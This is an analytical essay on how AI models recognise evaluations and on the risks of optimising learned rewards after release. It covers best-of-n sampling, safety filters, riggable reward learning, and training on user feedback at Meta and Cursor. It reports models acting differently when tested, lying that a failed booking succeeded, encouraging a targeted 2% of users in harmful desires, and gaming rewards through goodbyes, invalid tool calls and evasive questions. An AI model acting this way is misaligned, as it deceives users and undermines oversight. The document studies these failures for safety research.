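*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition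 that it is being tested). The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, which had early access, thought this made its own tests less useful. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Most of these figures are based on what a model writes in its reasoning, which may be a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. In every model, a simple detector could use that activity to distinguish test questions from real conversations well above chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed, and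 the detector's reading for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. A low rate of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model does not recognise tests. The tests also differed from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the detector's success does not prove that the models use information about whether they are being tested.

The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. Many models also behave more safely when they mention a test, so test results would make developers too optimistic about their safety.

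Testing can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

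The models' behaviour seemed to depend on what they believed the test was for. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed its purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the pattern fits the evidence of reward-seeking in o3, whose honesty also depended on what it believed a grader wanted. If a policy has learned to work out what a grader rewards, its test results partly measure how well it guessed what the test was for.

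Developers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system instructions, tools and code. Their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. Recognising the test may have had little effect on cheating, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. OpenAI has found that each generation of models notices inconsistencies that the previous one missed, so developers will have to keep improving their tests.

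Developers can also watch a model do real work before releasing it to the public. OpenAI first restricted Astra's use inside the company, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, with monitoring that could alert people to stop it. Real work should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But coding tasks would reveal little about how a model responds to someone who asks for advice after a quarrel, and OpenAI said it had paid too little attention to such personal uses before the GPT-4o update.

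## Optimising a learned reward after release

Validation before release shows how a policy behaves at that point, but some developers keep optimising a learned reward afterwards. They can use a reward model to choose among several answers to each user's prompt, or keep training the policy on users' reactions. Skalse and colleagues' recommendation covers neither practice, because it puts all the optimisation before validation. Both could still be reasonable if optimising after release is no riskier than optimising before it.

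### Choosing answers by their scores

Best-of-n sampling never changes the policy's parameters, but it searches for a high-scoring answer to every prompt. Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 prompts with n = 16, so the reward model scores 160,000 answers. If users then send a million prompts a day, it scores 16 million answers daily. Users see the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, even when the reward model has badly overrated it, and the tests will have covered few of these errors.

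This risk differs from that of an ordinary chatbot mainly in degree, since any chatbot writes untested answers to new prompts. Best-of-n is also a fixed policy as long as the underlying policy, the reward model and n stay the same, so a developer can test it as a whole. The danger comes from testing the parts separately, or from raising n after the tests, which is tempting because it requires only more computing.

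In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how large n should be in best-of-n sampling. They compare the method to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. They call the value of n at which overoptimisation begins the *hacking threshold*.

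Their method for finding this threshold, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true reward. The true reward might come from a judge too expensive to use on every answer. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1. If t(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u, then the average true reward under best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫ t(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

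and HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of f is zero. Take the invented case t(u) = 2u − u^20. True reward then rises with rank up to about the 89th percentile and falls after that, so the very highest-scoring answers are only as good as the median one. The integral works out as 2n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20). This is 0.95 for a single answer, peaks at 1.49 with n = 8, and is down to 1.15 with n = 100.

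Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that f either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so a developer who has found a peak need not look for another. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad. If we add u^1000 to t(u) in the example, so that roughly the top 0.1% of answers are good, f falls from 1.50 at n = 8 to 1.24 at n = 100, then rises to 1.52 at n = 1,000. Developers should therefore compute the whole curve from their calibration data instead of stopping at the first turning point.

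In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misrank only the top 5%. They compared best-of-n with a softer rule that picks among the n answers at random but favours high scores. From about n = 50, the softer rule, with a well-chosen setting, earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also tested small reward models trained on a gold model's labels, as Gao and colleagues had done. HedgeTune found the threshold when there was one. If a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting gave its scores no weight.

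A single calibration of this kind is affordable, but it can go out of date when users start asking for different things.

### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems run a safety filter on the candidate answers before a reward model ranks them. Suppose that, for some prompt, one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter by mistake and scores higher than any safe answer. The chance that a batch of n answers contains at least one of these is

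1 − 0.999^n

which is 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000. The user sees the unsafe answer whenever the batch contains one, because it has the highest score. If the system instead picked at random from the answers that passed, and nearly all of them did, the user would see an unsafe one about 0.1% of the time, whatever the size of n.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call it *safety hacking* when the system selects an unsafe answer that passes the learned filter. They prove that the risk depends on which answers get the highest scores. If unsafe answers become overwhelmingly more common than safe ones as the score rises, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of sampled answers, n, grows. This can happen even if the filter and the reward model are almost perfectly accurate on average.

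A larger n would instead make the system safer if the reward model scored the unsafe answers below all the safe ones, since a user would then see an unsafe answer only when no safe one had passed the filter. To test how real reward models rank safe and unsafe answers, Wachi and colleagues used a language model with 7 billion parameters to sample 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from public tests of harmful behaviour. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and treated a second classifier's verdicts as correct.

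With the Beaver reward model, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a reward model from the Skywork series, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. The prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, so ordinary use would produce much lower rates, and the second classifier also makes mistakes. Even so, a developer cannot judge the safety of such a system from the filter's accuracy alone.

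Developers can limit the damage by restricting how far selection moves away from the answers that passed the filter. If a fraction κ of those answers are unsafe, and the chi-squared divergence from them is at most χ², then the fraction of selected answers that are unsafe is at most

κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ))

For κ = 0.1% and χ² = 1, the limit is 3.3% for any n. The restriction cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has already let through, and it does not always help. In the Skywork experiment, a method with this kind of limit selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Wachi and colleagues assume that the system generates its candidates independently. They suggest that an agent that uses the scores to guide each step of its search might amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

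### When a policy can influence what it learns to want

Unlike best-of-n, training on live users' reactions can change the reward model, and those reactions depend partly on what the policy has done. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this situation for an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it.

They define two properties that a reward-learning process should have. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent will learn is the same, on average, whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the process is *riggable*, and the agent can steer its learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

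Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child will earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor". If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

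Now suppose asking the mother loses the child a point, whichever goal turns out to be right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But a child who wanted to be either a banker or a doctor would do better not to ask her. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward under every possible goal in this way.

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and before the toss the program can reverse its goal, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

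Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and this seems to include learning from live feedback. They propose having the agent maximise the reward that people would have specified if nobody had switched the agent on, because it can't change that reward by manipulating people now. Nobody can observe what a chatbot's users would have preferred if they had never used it, although judgements from people who haven't used it might be a rough substitute.

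The theory describes an agent that understands how it learns and plans accordingly. A chatbot trained only to get a good reaction to its current answer has no incentive to change what users will like next month. It can still learn to get good reactions in ways that harm users.

### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models playing the users. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talk to the simulated users, trained it directly on the users' positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

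The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, although it had already been through safety training. In one task, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs, and gave better ratings to answers that supported it, so the model learned to encourage them.

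Few real users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the task with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from background information about their character, and the result held even when that information did not describe them as gullible. In a product with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people.

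Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, as the model scored the same before and after training with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the task about harmful desires, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

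Williams and colleagues point out that before release, a model usually knows nothing about the paid labeller who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labellers have in common. After release, the feedback comes from users, who reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to each of them.

The researchers designed the experiment's simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not evidence of how many real users would do the same. But it does show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users who reward harmful answers.

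### Meta's heart emojis

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained language models on reactions from real users. People using Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a message, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

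| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from the users in the test. The 28% gain amounted to about 280 extra Love reactions per million messages and was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

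The increase in "bye" was reward hacking. Users often send a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in message after message, mostly when the user's prompt was unclear. Han and colleagues saw no visible hacking in the version with the lower weight, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. It also ended messages with a question about half as often as the version trained without Love.

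Accuracy tests would not have predicted this. The team had checked the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn Love reactions, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live reactions. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would earn more Love reactions. The team's mistake was treating a Love reaction as a sign of a good conversation. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

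Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the hacking, and they suggest rewarding predicted Love only when the helpfulness score is high. They could compare the versions because Meta trained on a batch of past reactions instead of updating the chatbot continuously. The training was much like training on paid labels, except that ordinary users tried the hacked version before anyone had ruled it out.

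### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on live feedback much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method Cursor was using by March 2026 for its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

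In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor had earlier used a similar method for Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses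 with edits would have fallen sharply if staff had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

The post describes rewards computed from users' behaviour and does not mention a reward model trained on preferences. It is therefore evidence about optimising a proxy on live users, and only indirect evidence about optimising a learned reward. It is also a company's account of its own product, and it reports only the reward hacking that staff found.

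### Whether live feedback corrects itself

Supporters of live training can argue that a frozen reward model goes out of date as users' needs change, and that fresh feedback can remove exploits, as it did in the Atari experiments. Live training also avoids simulating users, which Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of making training realistic. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and behave differently in it.

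Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. Each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument is convincing when users can see the failure. For example, a programmer soon notices code that does not run, and probably deletes it.

The argument is weaker when users approve of the fault. Someone who receives flattery or a false booking confirmation may send a heart, and training on that feedback then makes the problem worse. Users' annoyance also helps only if it affects the reward. Programmers presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples.

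The second defence is that developers can undo frequent, small updates. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and a company that replaces its model several times a day should be able to do this faster. Best-of-n is even easier to reverse, since a developer can change the reward model or set n to 1 without any training. But restoring an old version does not undo the harm to people who have already followed bad advice.

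Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose each update makes a model 1% less likely to correct a user's mistake, and the developer releases four updates a day. After 30 days, the model corrects mistakes only 30% as often as it did at the start (0.99^120 ≈ 0.30). A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss this decline. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal it, if the developer measured how often the model corrects mistakes.

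### Safeguards that developers can rebuild

When a policy trains on live users instead of in a controlled setting, people experience its mistakes while it is still learning. Developers can limit the harm by giving each update to a small share of users first and by restricting what the policy can do without approval, but they cannot reduce it to the level of harm from training a chatbot in a sandbox.

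Developers also lose the chance for people to examine each version thoroughly before release. Five hours is enough for automatic tests, but not for expert testing, which takes weeks, or an audit for hidden faults. A developer could audit one version a month and go back to the last one that passed if something went wrong. The versions in between would get only automatic tests, so the developer would need to limit how far they could drift from the audited one.

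Independent feedback is easier to restore. A company could pay reviewers to judge a sample of real conversations, with users' permission, and keep those judgements out of training, whereas the A/B test of the GPT-4o update largely judged the policy by the kind of reaction that had trained it. The reviewers would need to look separately at groups who may be easy to exploit, such as people who seem lonely or very dependent on the chatbot, since a random sample might include few of them. If the policy couldn't see users' profiles and past conversations, it would have more difficulty targeting particular users, but useful personalisation would be lost.

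A developer using best-of-n can regain most of the benefit of pre-release testing by testing the complete system at the n that users will get and repeating the tests whenever n, the filter or the reward model changes.

When a system's reward can change after release, outsiders also need to know what it is optimising. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers keep a public record of this for as long as the system is in use. A Reward Report would state which feedback the system uses, what it optimises and why, and which events require the developer to update the report. The aim is to let regulators and other third parties audit these choices and challenge them in court. A report would not detect reward hacking by itself, but it could help reviewers anticipate it. For example, if Cursor had published a list of the interactions it excluded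 from training, someone might have asked what the model would learn when broken tool calls never counted against it.
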